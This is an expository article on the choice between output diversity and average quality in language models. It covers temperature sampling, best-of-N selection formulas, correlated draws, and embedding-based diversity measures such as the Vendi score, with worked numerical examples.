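# Diversity versus average quality in language-model outputs

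## What is the choice between variety and average quality?

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece partly by chance, so it will usually give different answers to the same question. Someone who uses the first answer wants a model whose typical answer is good. But if they ask for fifty answers and keep the best, the quality of the other forty-nine doesn't matter, and they may do better with a model whose answers vary widely, even if those answers are a little worse on average.

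The choice between variety and average quality comes up mostly when people want ideas for products, names, research proposals or story plots. It is older than language models, and most of the theory comes from innovation-management researchers who studied teams of people brainstorming.

### How a language model draws an output

The small pieces, called tokens, are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A model has a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token and converts the scores into probabilities. A routine called the decoder then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

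Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a case small enough to check by hand. A customer has asked about a refund, and the model's whole vocabulary consists of four tokens, each of which starts a different action: look up the order, escalate the case, ask the customer to clarify, deny the request. Their scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. If z is a token's score, then

probability of the token = exp(z / T) ÷ (the sum of exp(z / T) over all tokens)

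where T is a setting called the temperature. The same four scores give quite different distributions as T changes:

| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask to clarify | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the most likely option, and as T approaches zero the decoder looks up the order every time. Higher temperatures flatten the distribution, raising the rate of outright denials from about two runs in a hundred to about eight. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2026) points out that temperature changes how widely the decoder explores but not what the model has learned.

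A higher temperature flattens the distribution over next tokens, which makes output more varied but also gives more weight to tokens that make no sense in context. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, asked language models for product ideas and found that output often became unstable at temperatures above 1. Many decoders therefore exclude the least likely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

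These small draws compound over a whole answer. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 possible sequences of just twenty tokens, so two long answers will almost never match word for word. But random word choice does not guarantee varied content, and the two answers can easily contain the same idea. When Terwiesch and colleagues asked o3-mini, an OpenAI model, for products to sell to college students, a disproportionate number of its ideas involved desk organisers.

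The developers of the leading commercial models have restricted or deprecated the temperature setting, which many explanations still present as the user's way to control variety. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the setting unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none", an option GPT-6 Astra lacks. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that Claude Opus 4.7 and later models return an error for any temperature other than the default, and that developers should steer the model through the prompt. Google Cloud deprecated the setting for its Gemini 3 models, saying that the model "manages its own sampling", and its checklists for Gemini 4 also tell developers to stop requesting several candidate answers in one call. Users of these models can still seek variety by repeating a request, rewording it or using another model. People who run a downloadable model on their own machines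 can also control the decoder.

The training that produces the scores matters more. A model first learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues a text in any of the many ways people might have. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and declines dangerous requests. Developers train the model on examples of good responses, shift its probabilities toward the kind of answer people prefer when they compare two, or reward answers that pass some test.

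Temperature rescales the scores when the model is used, whereas post-training changes the scores themselves. In the refund example, if post-training had raised the score for looking up the order from 2.5 to 5.5, the probability of that action would be 97 per cent instead of 64 at temperature 1, and still 79 per cent at temperature 2. Mode collapse is when training concentrates a model's outputs on a few typical answers although many good ones exist, and raising the temperature does little to fix it.

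### One answer, or the best of many

An output's quality can't be known in advance, so it is convenient to treat it as a random draw from a probability distribution, which the innovation literature calls the parent distribution. The distribution's mean is the expected quality of a single output, and its standard deviation, the quality spread, measures how much quality varies around the mean. Both describe one source on one task, such as a particular model with a particular prompt.

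In customer support, each customer gets one sampled reply. Hydari and Iqbal describe an agent that, given the same message, asks a clarifying question in one run, checks the account in another and recommends escalation in a third. A superb answer to one customer doesn't help another who is wrongly refused. A company naming a new product, however, can ask for two hundred names and pick one, and customers never see the rest.

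*Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich, 2009) contrasts innovation with manufacturing. Most manufacturers would rather have 21 good production runs than one exceptional run and 20 runs of scrap, but an innovator would rather have one outstanding idea and 20 bad ones than 21 ideas that are merely good. The factory has to pay for its scrap, while the innovator can drop the bad ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues compare an idea to a financial option, whose owner can let it lapse, and say that "variance is your friend" because the idea's value cannot fall below zero.

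Girotra and colleagues illustrate the choice with two pools of ideas. In one, every idea scores 5 out of 10. In the other, half the ideas score 9 and half score 1. Both pools have a mean of 5, so a person who takes one idea at random should expect a 5 from either. If the person instead draws three ideas and keeps the best, a procedure known as best-of-N with N equal to 3, the uniform pool still yields a 5. The uneven pool yields at least one 9 in seven cases out of eight, which raises the expected result to 8. This assumes that the person can tell a 9 from a 1. Someone who cannot is effectively picking at random and should still expect a 5.

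Generating many ideas used to be expensive. Terwiesch and colleagues cite estimates that each idea costs companies tens to hundreds of dollars, including meetings, travel and overheads. With a language model, another idea costs almost nothing, though someone still has to judge it.

Whether the mean or the best output matters depends on whether anyone selects among the outputs afterwards. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) sorts tasks roughly by type: variation helps in brainstorming and creative writing but hurts in factual questions, reasoning and safety. This sorting is helpful, but it doesn't account for selection. A programmer with reliable tests can generate twenty versions of a function and keep one that passes, so nineteen failures are harmless even though the task has a right answer. A service that sends each child a newly generated bedtime story that no one has read first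 depends on average quality, even though the task is creative.

### Why benchmarks report averages

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Testers usually run a model on each task, score the outputs and publish the mean. For tasks with one right answer, the mean is the share of correct answers, which is what a user who takes outputs as they come can expect. The mean is also easier to compare between laboratories than the quality of the best output, which rises with the number of draws and depends on who chooses. Two laboratories that report best-of-N scores must agree on N and on the judge before anyone can compare their figures, but they can compare means without either agreement.

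Girotra and colleagues found the same habit outside computing, in research on brainstorming. Most earlier studies counted ideas, and the few that looked at quality measured the average, often using ratings from one or two research assistants. Girotra and colleagues argued that this is the wrong measure for studying how innovation works.

A tester who draws only one answer per question also cannot tell how much quality varies on any one question, because the differences among the scores reflect both the difficulty of the questions and luck. Terwiesch and colleagues had a similar problem when they gathered earlier experiments on machine creativity to compare how varied the ideas were. They could not use one public dataset because it held only one idea per model.

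### Four properties that are easy to confuse

"Variety" can mean several things, and people often switch between meanings when they argue about it. In an invented example, two sources each propose four cheap products for students, and a panel scores each idea from 0 to 10 for quality and for novelty, meaning how much it differs from existing products.

| Source | Idea | Quality | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
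| A | Clip-on reading lamp | 5 | 1 |
| A | Shower caddy that drains | 5 | 2 |
| A | Roll-up laundry rack | 6 | 3 |
| A | Lunch box with an ice pack | 4 | 1 |
| B | Water bottle that folds flat | 9 | 2 |
| B | Water bottle with a pocket for keys | 7 | 3 |
| B | Water bottle with a clock in the lid | 3 | 5 |
| B | Water bottle that plays a tune when empty | 1 | 9 |

Both sets have a mean quality of 5, so a benchmark would score them equally. Source A has greater set diversity because its ideas cover light, washing, laundry and food, while source B's are all about water bottles. But source A's ideas are all mediocre, with a quality spread of about 0.7 points and a best score of 6. Source B's quality is less even, with a spread of about 3.2 points and a best score of 9. Source B is therefore better for a company that will make only one product and can recognise the good idea.

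Novelty is different from both variety and quality. Source A's ideas are unlike each other, but campus shops already sell all of them. The musical bottle is the most novel idea in the table and also the worst, while the best idea is a product that already exists. Terwiesch and colleagues found almost no relation between novelty and quality in 400 real ideas. The correlation between novelty and purchase intent, the average stated likelihood that surveyed consumers would buy the product, was −0.08 and not statistically significant.

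Quality and novelty are properties of a single idea, while mean quality and quality spread summarise the scores of many ideas from one source. Set diversity requires at least two ideas to compare, and it can be measured without judging their quality. Terwiesch and colleagues illustrate the comparison with an adjustable book holder, an adjustable laptop stand and a strap that fastens a water bottle to a backpack. The book holder and the laptop stand are similar, since both prop something up for a student who is reading, and the strap differs greatly from both. Software makes the same comparison using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together.

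Still, if similar ideas tend to earn similar scores, a more diverse set of ideas should have a wider spread of quality, with more high scores and more low ones. This needs to be tested, and the result may differ from task to task.

### The claim in its strong and weak forms

The strong form of the claim is that choosing from a varied pool of outputs works better than using the highest-scoring model. Taken literally, this would mean that a company should ignore benchmark averages whenever it plans to pick the best of several outputs.

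Terwiesch and colleagues' own experiment is a counterexample. They compared 200 product ideas from business students, collected in 2021 before chatbots were common, with 200 from GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. The students' ideas were much more diverse, but their mean purchase intent was 40 per cent, against 46 per cent for GPT-4 with a plain prompt and 49 per cent when the prompt included successful past ideas. Despite the students' greater variety of content, the spread in quality was about the same in all three groups. Because the students and GPT-4 also contributed equal numbers of ideas, GPT-4's higher mean gave it 35 of the 40 best ideas overall.

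In its weak form, the claim is that a varied pool beats the highest-scoring model under stated conditions. Girotra and colleagues name four variables that determine how good the selected idea will be: the mean quality of the ideas, their number, the variance in their quality, and the selector's ability to recognise the best. The more varied source therefore needs a spread in quality wide enough to make up for its lower mean at the number of draws the user can make. The wider spread must include more very good ideas, since extra bad ones don't help. The selector, whether a person or a program, must also be able to find the good ideas and discard the rest with little effort. Girotra and colleagues add that the benefit of variance holds for almost all commonly used distributions of quality.

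## When does a more variable source beat one that is better on average?

Suppose for now that the selector always keeps the best output in the pool. Then only three of the four variables that Girotra and colleagues name still matter: the mean quality, the spread in quality and the number of draws. If quality also follows a bell curve, these three combine into a formula simple enough to calculate by hand.

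### Where the theory comes from

Economists had noticed by the 1970s that a risky option can be worth trying first even if it is worse on average. Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) describes a research department that wants a cheaper way to make a commodity. It can develop two technologies but will use only one. Alpha would save either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega would save 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. Alpha saves more on average (77.5 against 48), costs less to develop (15 against 20) and takes one period instead of two. With interest at 10 per cent a period, alpha is worth 55.5 after costs and omega 19.7, so a department that could develop only one should choose alpha.

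A department that can develop both projects, one after the other, should start with omega, even though alpha is better by every standard measure. If omega works, the department gets 240 and can stop, and if it fails, alpha is still available. A department that starts with alpha will want to try omega anyway whenever alpha yields only 55, which happens half the time. Starting with omega is therefore worth slightly more, 56.3 compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha.

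Weitzman's general rule assigns each option a reservation price, the sure reward that would leave the searcher indifferent between taking it and paying to try the option. This price is about 58.0 for omega and 55.8 for alpha. The searcher tries the options in descending order of price and stops once the best reward so far exceeds every remaining price. Spreading out an option's top outcomes raises its price, but rearranging the outcomes below the price doesn't change it, so how bad an option's failures are has no effect on when to try it.

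Weitzman's searcher opens one box at a time, but someone who asks a language model for fifty names gets all fifty before choosing. That is closer to the problem Dahan and Mendelson studied in *An Extreme-Value Model of Concept Testing* (2001), where a company tests several product concepts and wants the most profitable. They used extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest value in a sample. Girotra and colleagues adopted this model of ideas as repeated draws and added the fourth variable, the group's ability to discern quality, because the statistics of maxima assume that someone can tell which idea is best. Since nobody knows what a raw idea is worth, they define its quality as its expected value if the organisation goes on to invest in it sensibly.

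### The expected best of N draws

Let a source have mean quality μ and quality spread σ, and let its scores follow a normal distribution, the bell curve. Each score then equals μ + σZ, where Z is a draw from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Adding μ and multiplying by σ do not change which draw is the largest, so

expected best of N = μ + σ × m(N)

where m(N) is the expected largest of N standard normal draws. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, set out the derivation of m(N). If Φ(z) is the probability that one draw falls below z, then N independent draws all fall below z with probability Φ(z)^N. Differentiating gives the probability density of the largest draw, and averaging z over that density gives

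m(N) = N ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(N−1) dz

where φ is the bell curve itself. The integral is 0 for one draw and 1/√π, about 0.56, for two. It has no closed form for general N, but a computer can evaluate it easily, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists the values up to N = 200:

| N | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m(N) | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.25 | 2.51 | 2.75 |

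The expected best of ten draws is about one and a half standard deviations above the mean. The next ninety draws add less than one more, and the hundred after that add a quarter. The common approximation √(2 ln N) captures this slow growth but is far too high for small pools. At N = 10 it gives 2.15 instead of about 1.5.

### The break-even rule

In an invented example, unrelated to the student products above, source A has a mean of 7.0 and a spread of 0.5, while source B has a mean of 6.8 and a spread of 1.0. A benchmark that reports averages would rank A first.

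| Draws (N) | Expected best from A | Expected best from B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.00 | 6.80 |
| 2 | 7.28 | 7.36 |
| 5 | 7.58 | 7.96 |
| 10 | 7.77 | 8.34 |
| 100 | 8.25 | 9.31 |

A is better for someone who will take a single output, and B is better for anyone who can draw two or more. Setting the two formulas against each other and rearranging gives the general rule. The more variable source has the better expected best once

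m(N) > (gap in means) ÷ (gap in spreads)

For A and B, the right-hand side is 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, and m(2) is 0.56, so the condition holds from N = 2. If B's spread were no wider than A's, B would do worse than A at every N because its mean is lower.

Because m(N) grows so slowly, the number of draws B needs to overtake A rises steeply as B's mean falls. B would need 4 draws with a mean of 6.5, 28 with a mean of 6.0, and more than 400 with a mean of 5.5. The more variable source does eventually win if quality really is normal. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) gives the limiting result for outputs from a mixture of normal distributions: as draws accumulate, the component with the largest variance determines the maximum, and the means matter only if the variances are equal. But thirty draws may be too few to get close to that limit.

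Wang and colleagues tested the formula on twelve tasks, ranging from speeding up code for graphics chips to writing formal proofs. A program scores every attempt at these tasks, so the judge is close to perfect. They compared a single AI agent working alone for twelve hours with a team of ten such agents that shared a forum. With 100 agents in total, a user gets either 100 solo attempts or 10 team attempts. On one machine-learning task, the solo agents averaged 52.1 with a spread of 11.8, and the teams averaged 79.0 with a spread of 8.5. The formula predicts a score of about 82 for the best of 100 solo agents and about 92 for the best of 10 teams, a lead of 13 per cent for the teams. The measured lead was 17 per cent. The teams, which had the higher mean, stayed ahead even though the solo agents had a wider spread and ten times as many attempts. Across all twelve tasks, the formula correctly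 predicted which source would be ahead on nine.

In the same experiments, one agent running GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, scored higher than one team of agents running the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B on a task in formalising mathematics. But GPT-5.6-sol's scores varied little from run to run, so running it repeatedly gained little. Eight Qwen teams, which cost the same as five GPT-5.6-sol agents, reached 52.0, while the five agents reached 47.9.

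Wang and Ying (2026), in *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, found a cleaner crossover in image generators, with both sources drawing the same number of outputs. They compared SD3.5-M, an image model, with versions trained further to earn higher scores. They generated 128 images per prompt and averaged the best score over every possible subset of N images, using the same program to score the images and pick the best one. On hard prompts that asked for particular combinations of objects, one of the further-trained versions averaged 0.235 for a single image, against 0.180 for the original. At 16 images it led by only 0.507 to 0.498. The two were level at 32, and at 128 the original was ahead, 0.685 to 0.666. The further-trained models stayed ahead in two other tests. Their lead shrank when the task was to render text inside an image, and held steady on a measure of human preference.

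### When the draws resemble one another

The formula assumes that the draws are independent. Ten ideas from one brainstorming session often aren't, because if the session starts from a promising theme all ten will tend to be good, and if it starts from a dull one all ten will tend to be poor. Let ρ be the correlation between the qualities of two outputs from the same pool, measured across many pools. Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed how to get from the independent case to any value of ρ. When ρ is zero or positive, the step is short. Write each quality as the mean plus a part that the whole pool shares and a part that belongs to the one output, a split that a proof in *The graph alignment problem* (2024) also uses:

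quality of output i = μ + σ√ρ × S + σ√(1−ρ) × Zᵢ

S is a single standard normal draw for the entire pool, and each output has its own Zᵢ. A lucky S lifts every output equally, so it has no influence on which one is best, and over many pools it averages to zero. Only the individual parts are left for the selector to exploit:

expected best of N = μ + σ√(1−ρ) × m(N)

Suppose B's outputs correlate at ρ = 0.75 while A's remain independent. Then three quarters of B's variance lies between pools and only a quarter within them, so B's standard deviation within a pool falls from 1.0 to √0.25 = 0.5, the same as A's. B's expected best of ten drops from 8.34 to 7.57, against 7.77 for A, and B trails by 0.2 however many outputs the user draws. With ten draws, B keeps its advantage only if ρ is below about 0.60, and with two draws, only if it is below about 0.27. If A's outputs also correlated at 0.75,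 both standard deviations would halve, and B would lead with three or more draws.

This makes it easy to measure the wrong spread. Ten outputs from one pool of B's will typically have a spread of about 0.5. The correlation has already reduced this figure, so it should go into the formula unadjusted. Taking one output from each of many pools will give a spread of 1.0, and using that figure would overestimate what any single pool can offer.

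Set diversity enters the theory through ρ, because ideas with similar content probably succeed or fail together. If a model answers a request for student products with ten desk organisers, all ten depend on whether students want desk organisers. Sending ten separate requests does not help if the model returns to the same theme each time. In *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024) compare searching for a product to searching for a gold mine. Each possible idea is a location, and its value is the density of gold there. If the density peaks in many separate places, digging near the first promising spot will probably miss the richest one, so the explorer should start from widely scattered points.

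The argument depends on the shape of the landscape. If neighbouring locations had completely unrelated amounts of gold, ten holes in one field would be as good as ten holes in ten fields, so diversity of content would gain nothing. If the ground rose smoothly to a single peak, the explorer could reach it by walking uphill from anywhere. Scattered starting points help between these extremes, where nearby ideas have similar values but distant ones do not. Whether product ideas or research proposals are like this is an empirical question.

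Once the draws are independent, making them still more different adds little. The lowest correlation that all pairs in a pool of N outputs can share is −1/(N−1), or about −0.11 for ten outputs. Even at that correlation, the spread term is only 5 per cent larger than for independent draws, and B's expected best of ten rises from 8.34 to 8.42. In this model, set diversity therefore helps almost entirely by removing positive correlation between outputs.

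### Ceilings and tails

Quality scores need not follow a bell curve. Wang and Ying give a version of the best-of-N formula that holds for any distribution. Rank everything a source might produce from worst to best, and let Q(u) be the score a fraction u of the way up the ranking. Then

expected best of N = ∫ Q(u) × N u^(N−1) du, for u from 0 to 1

The factor N u^(N−1) weights outputs by rank. With one draw, all ranks have equal weight, which gives the mean. With ten draws, half the weight falls on the top 7 per cent of outputs, and with a hundred draws, on the top 0.7 per cent. Two sources with the same mean and spread can differ greatly in those top ranks. The next table gives the expected gain over the mean, in units of the spread, for four distribution shapes.

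| Shape of the quality distribution | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long lower tail (mirrored exponential) | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Even between two limits (uniform) | 0.58 | 1.42 | 1.70 |
| Normal | 0.56 | 1.54 | 2.51 |
| Long upper tail (exponential) | 0.50 | 1.93 | 4.19 |

With two draws, the shape of the distribution barely matters. By a hundred draws, the source with a long upper tail gains four times as much from selection as the source with a long lower tail and the same spread. If A stayed normal but B's spread came from a long lower tail, B would lead very slightly from two to five draws. A would lead from six draws onward, reaching 8.25 to 7.79 at a hundred, because B's extra variance would consist mostly of bad outputs.

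This happened on one of the tasks where the normal formula gave Wang and colleagues the wrong answer. Solo agents on a problem about placing advertisements averaged 62.0 out of 100 with a spread of 17.9, much of it from runs that failed outright. The formula predicts a score of about 107 for the best of 100 such agents, above the maximum of 100. Their best score was actually slightly below that of ten teams, whose spread was only 1.8. Girotra and colleagues describe a similar result for human work. Singh and Fleming found that patents by lone inventors varied more in quality, as measured by citations, but that collaborators produced more very good patents and fewer bad ones.

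A ceiling on the scores has a milder effect. On a ten-point scale, the normal formula puts B's expected best just above 10 at a thousand draws, which is impossible, so the true curve must flatten before then. Once two models can both reach the top score within the available draws, a better mean or a wider spread no longer helps, which is why the lead shrank in Wang and Ying's text-rendering test.

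Fat upper tails have the opposite effect, and Girotra and colleagues treat them in their appendix. They assume that idea quality follows a generalised extreme-value distribution, a flexible family in which a parameter ξ sets the shape of the upper tail. Negative values of ξ give a hard upper limit, zero gives a thin tail, and positive values give a fat one. They chose this family partly because people drop many of their weak ideas before anyone else hears them, and they found that it fitted data from real organisations reasonably well. Their algebra implies

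expected best of N = mean + s × Γ(1−ξ) × (N^ξ − 1) ÷ ξ

where s is a scale that grows in proportion to the spread and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. If ξ is negative, the gain levels off. As ξ approaches zero it becomes s × ln N, so each tenfold increase in draws adds the same amount. If ξ is positive, the gain grows as a power of N, and the hundredth draw can still be well worth having.

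For two sources with the same ξ, Girotra and colleagues prove that the one with the higher variance has the better expected best if and only if Γ(1−ξ) is positive. The exception they allow for, when Γ(1−ξ) is not positive, has little practical effect. Γ(1−ξ) is positive whenever ξ is below 1, and variance in this family is finite only when ξ is below one half, so the condition holds whenever there are two finite variances to compare. The important restriction is that both sources must have the same ξ. If they differ in shape, the higher-variance source can lose its advantage, as in the example with the long lower tail.

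### Widening the spread instead of raising the mean

The theory also applies to how an organisation should try to improve its ideas. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues, 2024) studies Netflix's A/B tests, which compare a random group of users who receive a change with the rest. Most changes have effects close to zero, but some help and some harm. The paper models each idea's true effect as a draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and spread τ. The mean is zero or negative because a mature product has already had its easy improvements. The company tests its ideas and keeps those it expects to help.

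The best achievable return rises as μ rises toward zero and as τ grows. Sudijono and colleagues conclude that a company should raise the average quality of its ideas and, if that proves difficult, increase their diversity. They use "diversity" to mean τ, the spread in quality, rather than how much the ideas differ in content.

As an invented example, suppose the average idea harms the product by one unit, the spread is also one unit, and the tests are large enough to reveal each idea's true effect. A company that keeps only the helpful ideas gains about 0.08 units per idea tested. Raising the average idea from harmful to neutral would increase the gain to 0.40, and so would doubling the spread while the average idea stays just as harmful.

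Unlike best-of-N, which keeps only one idea, this company keeps every idea that helps, but both benefit from the spread because they drop the failures. The calculation leaves out the cost of building and testing each idea. Sudijono and colleagues found that these costs reduce the number of tests worth running, but at the costs they tried, the best number was still several times what Netflix ran.

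## How is the variety of a set of outputs measured?

Researchers need quality scores from many pools to estimate ρ, the correlation in quality between outputs from the same pool. They can compute measures of set diversity from the outputs alone, which makes these measures easier to obtain, but they are only a proxy for ρ. A similarity of 0.7 between two ideas does not imply that their qualities correlate at 0.7.

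Every measure requires choosing how to tell whether two outputs are alike and how to combine many such comparisons into one number. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) catalogued 21 embedding-based measures. They found that researchers had sometimes published one calculation under several names and had also used a single name for different calculations.

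Su and colleagues sort the measures into four families, which score a set of embeddings by the distances between pairs, the shape of the space they fill, how they are distributed, or a network that links them. To test the measures, they use a framework that Andy Stirling proposed in 2007. It splits diversity into the number of categories in a set (variety), how evenly the items fall into them (balance) and how different the categories are from one another (disparity). Suppose ten product ideas for students address five needs. If six of the ideas are about storage, the set has poor balance, and if all five needs arise in a dorm room, it has poor disparity.

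### Word overlap

The simplest measures look for repeated wording. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and

distinct-n = number of different n-grams in the set ÷ total number of n-grams in the set

A score near 1 means that hardly any phrase recurs. Self-BLEU also counts short word sequences. It is based on BLEU, a machine-translation score that measures how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in a reference text, with a penalty for texts that are too short. Self-BLEU scores each output in a set against all the others and averages the results, so a high value means a repetitive set.

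Both measures detect copied phrases and stock openings, but they can score two wordings of the same idea as more varied than two different ideas. For example, the invented product ideas "a strap that clips a water bottle to a backpack" and "a harness that holds your flask on your rucksack" describe the same product but share no two-word sequence, so distinct-2 is 1, the maximum. "A lamp that clips to a desk" and "a fan that clips to a desk" are different products, but only 8 of their 12 two-word sequences are distinct, so distinct-2 is 0.67.

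Dhingra describes research by Xu and colleagues in which language models wrote stories that differed in wording but repeated plot elements. Distinct-n tends to fall as texts get longer, because common words and phrases recur.

### Average similarity between embeddings

The programs that produce embeddings, called embedding models, usually give each text several hundred numbers or more, and texts with related meanings get lists that point in similar directions. Terwiesch and colleagues used the Universal Sentence Encoder, which produces 512 numbers for each idea. The usual comparison between two lists a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

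cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squares. The result is 1 when the lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With only two numbers per text, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) have a similarity of 0. Negative values are possible but rare in practice.

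The most common way to score a whole set is to average over all its pairs:

mean pairwise similarity = sum of the cosines of all pairs ÷ number of pairs

Suppose a model returns three outputs, two of them identical and the third unrelated. The three pairs have similarities of 1, 0 and 0, so the mean similarity is 1/3. Many papers subtract this mean from 1, which gives 2/3 here, so that a higher score means more diversity.

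A variant compares each output with the average embedding of all the other outputs. Suppose a set has two identical outputs and one unrelated output. For each identical output, the others are its copy and the unrelated output. Their average points halfway between the two, so the similarity is 0.71. For the unrelated output, the similarity is 0. The average of the three similarities is 0.47.

Mean pairwise similarity measures how tightly a set of outputs clusters, but not how many separate ideas it contains. If every pair in a set of ten outputs has a similarity of 0.8, the mean is 0.8. If nine outputs are identical and the tenth is unrelated, 36 of the 45 pairs score 1 and the rest score 0, so the mean is again 0.8. The second set offers only two distinct outputs to choose from, instead of ten mild variations.

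It is also hard to know what counts as a high similarity score. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed a disputed claim that language models converge on the same answers. They measured the similarity of answers from 43 models to 50 open-ended prompts. Pairs of answers to different prompts had a median similarity of about 0.11, while pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas had a median of 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how they identified the ideas. Answers to the same prompt share a topic, vocabulary and format, which raise the score even when the ideas differ.

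Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, drew 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts and computed the mean pairwise similarity for each prompt, using the same embedding model as Schaeffer and colleagues. After the models were trained to follow instructions, most prompts scored above 0.7, but answers with different ideas would score roughly that high anyway. The paper also prints sample answers that read as paraphrases of one another, and these are better evidence of repetition than the similarity scores.

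### Trees and nearest neighbours

A measure can use only the closest pairs instead of averaging over all of them. A minimum spanning tree connects all the outputs in a set with links whose total length is as small as possible, where the length of a link is one minus the cosine similarity of the two outputs it joins. The tree for N outputs has N − 1 links, and Terwiesch and colleagues report their mean length. For the three outputs, the tree has a link of length 0 between the identical pair and a link of length 1 to the unrelated text, so the mean is 0.5.

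Another measure is the average distance from each output to its nearest neighbour. The three outputs have nearest-neighbour distances of 0, 0 and 1, which average to 1/3. This measure is good at detecting near-duplicates, but it doesn't show how many there are of each. A set in which every idea appears twice scores 0, as does a set that repeats one idea throughout.

Terwiesch and colleagues also use nearest neighbours to measure coverage, which compares two sets. They measured the distance from each of 200 student ideas to the closest idea in a pool generated by GPT-4o. A low average distance means that the pool has something close to most of the students' ideas, and the largest distance is for the student idea that the pool matches worst. Coverage depends on the choice of reference set, while the other measures depend only on the set itself. A good idea that no student thought of adds nothing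 to the score. Adding ideas to a pool can never make its coverage worse, so larger pools tend to score better.

### Counting distinct ideas

A more direct approach is to group outputs that express the same idea and count the groups. The three outputs form two groups, so the distinct count is 2. This number is easy to understand, but a person or a program has to decide which outputs are equivalent. The count also doesn't measure how evenly the outputs are spread across the groups. A set of 100 outputs with 99 copies of one idea and one of another has the same count as a set split 50–50 between two ideas.

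Ecologists deal with imbalance by calculating an effective number of species. If p is the share of the population that belongs to each species, then

effective number = exp(−sum of p × ln p)

The effective number of species in a population is 5 when the population is spread evenly over five species, and it falls toward 1 as one species takes over. Schaeffer and colleagues applied this measure to metaphors about time in 750 answers from 15 models. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, classified each answer by what it compared time to. Of the 617 answers that offered a single metaphor, 85 per cent compared time to a river, and the effective number was 1.86. Another 132 answers offered several metaphors, and including them raised the effective number to 6.23.

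The choice of what to count therefore more than tripled the result. The 1.86 could also mislead a reader into thinking there were two equally popular metaphors, when there was one dominant metaphor and some rare ones. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend reporting the share of the most common idea alongside the effective number.

### The Vendi score

Grouping requires a yes-or-no decision about each pair, although similarity comes in degrees. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted the effective number so that it works directly on similarities. Put the similarity of every pair of outputs into an N × N table, with 1 on the diagonal because every output is identical to itself. Divide the table by N and find its eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is a number λ for which some list of numbers, multiplied by the table, comes out unchanged except that every entry is λ times as large. Then

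Vendi score = exp(−sum of λ × ln λ)

For the three outputs, the rows of the table are (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Dividing the table by 3 and multiplying it by the list (1, 1, 0) gives (2/3, 2/3, 0), which is 2/3 times the original list, so 2/3 is an eigenvalue. In the same way, the list (0, 0, 1) gives the eigenvalue 1/3, and (1, −1, 0) gives 0. The nonzero eigenvalues are the shares of the two ideas among the outputs. The score is exp(0.667 × 0.405 + 0.333 × 1.099) = exp(0.637), or about 1.89. It is slightly below 2 because one idea is more common than the other.

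The Vendi score is N if all N outputs are completely different and 1 if they are all identical. Friedman and Dieng point out that average similarity becomes less sensitive as a set becomes more diverse, whereas the Vendi score keeps rising in proportion to the set's diversity. The next table shows this for sets of sixteen outputs in which different ideas are completely unrelated.

| Contents of the set | Distinct count | Vendi score | Mean pairwise distance | Mean tree link | Mean nearest-neighbour distance |
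|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ideas, 8 copies each | 2 | 2.0 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 4 ideas, 4 copies each | 4 | 4.0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 8 ideas, 2 copies each | 8 | 8.0 | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 16 ideas, 1 copy each | 16 | 16.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 ideas, one with 13 copies | 4 | 2.0 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

Going from eight ideas to sixteen doubles the Vendi score but raises the mean pairwise distance by only 0.07. In the last row, where one idea takes up most of the set, the distinct count and the tree length are the same as for four equally common ideas, but the Vendi score is half as large.

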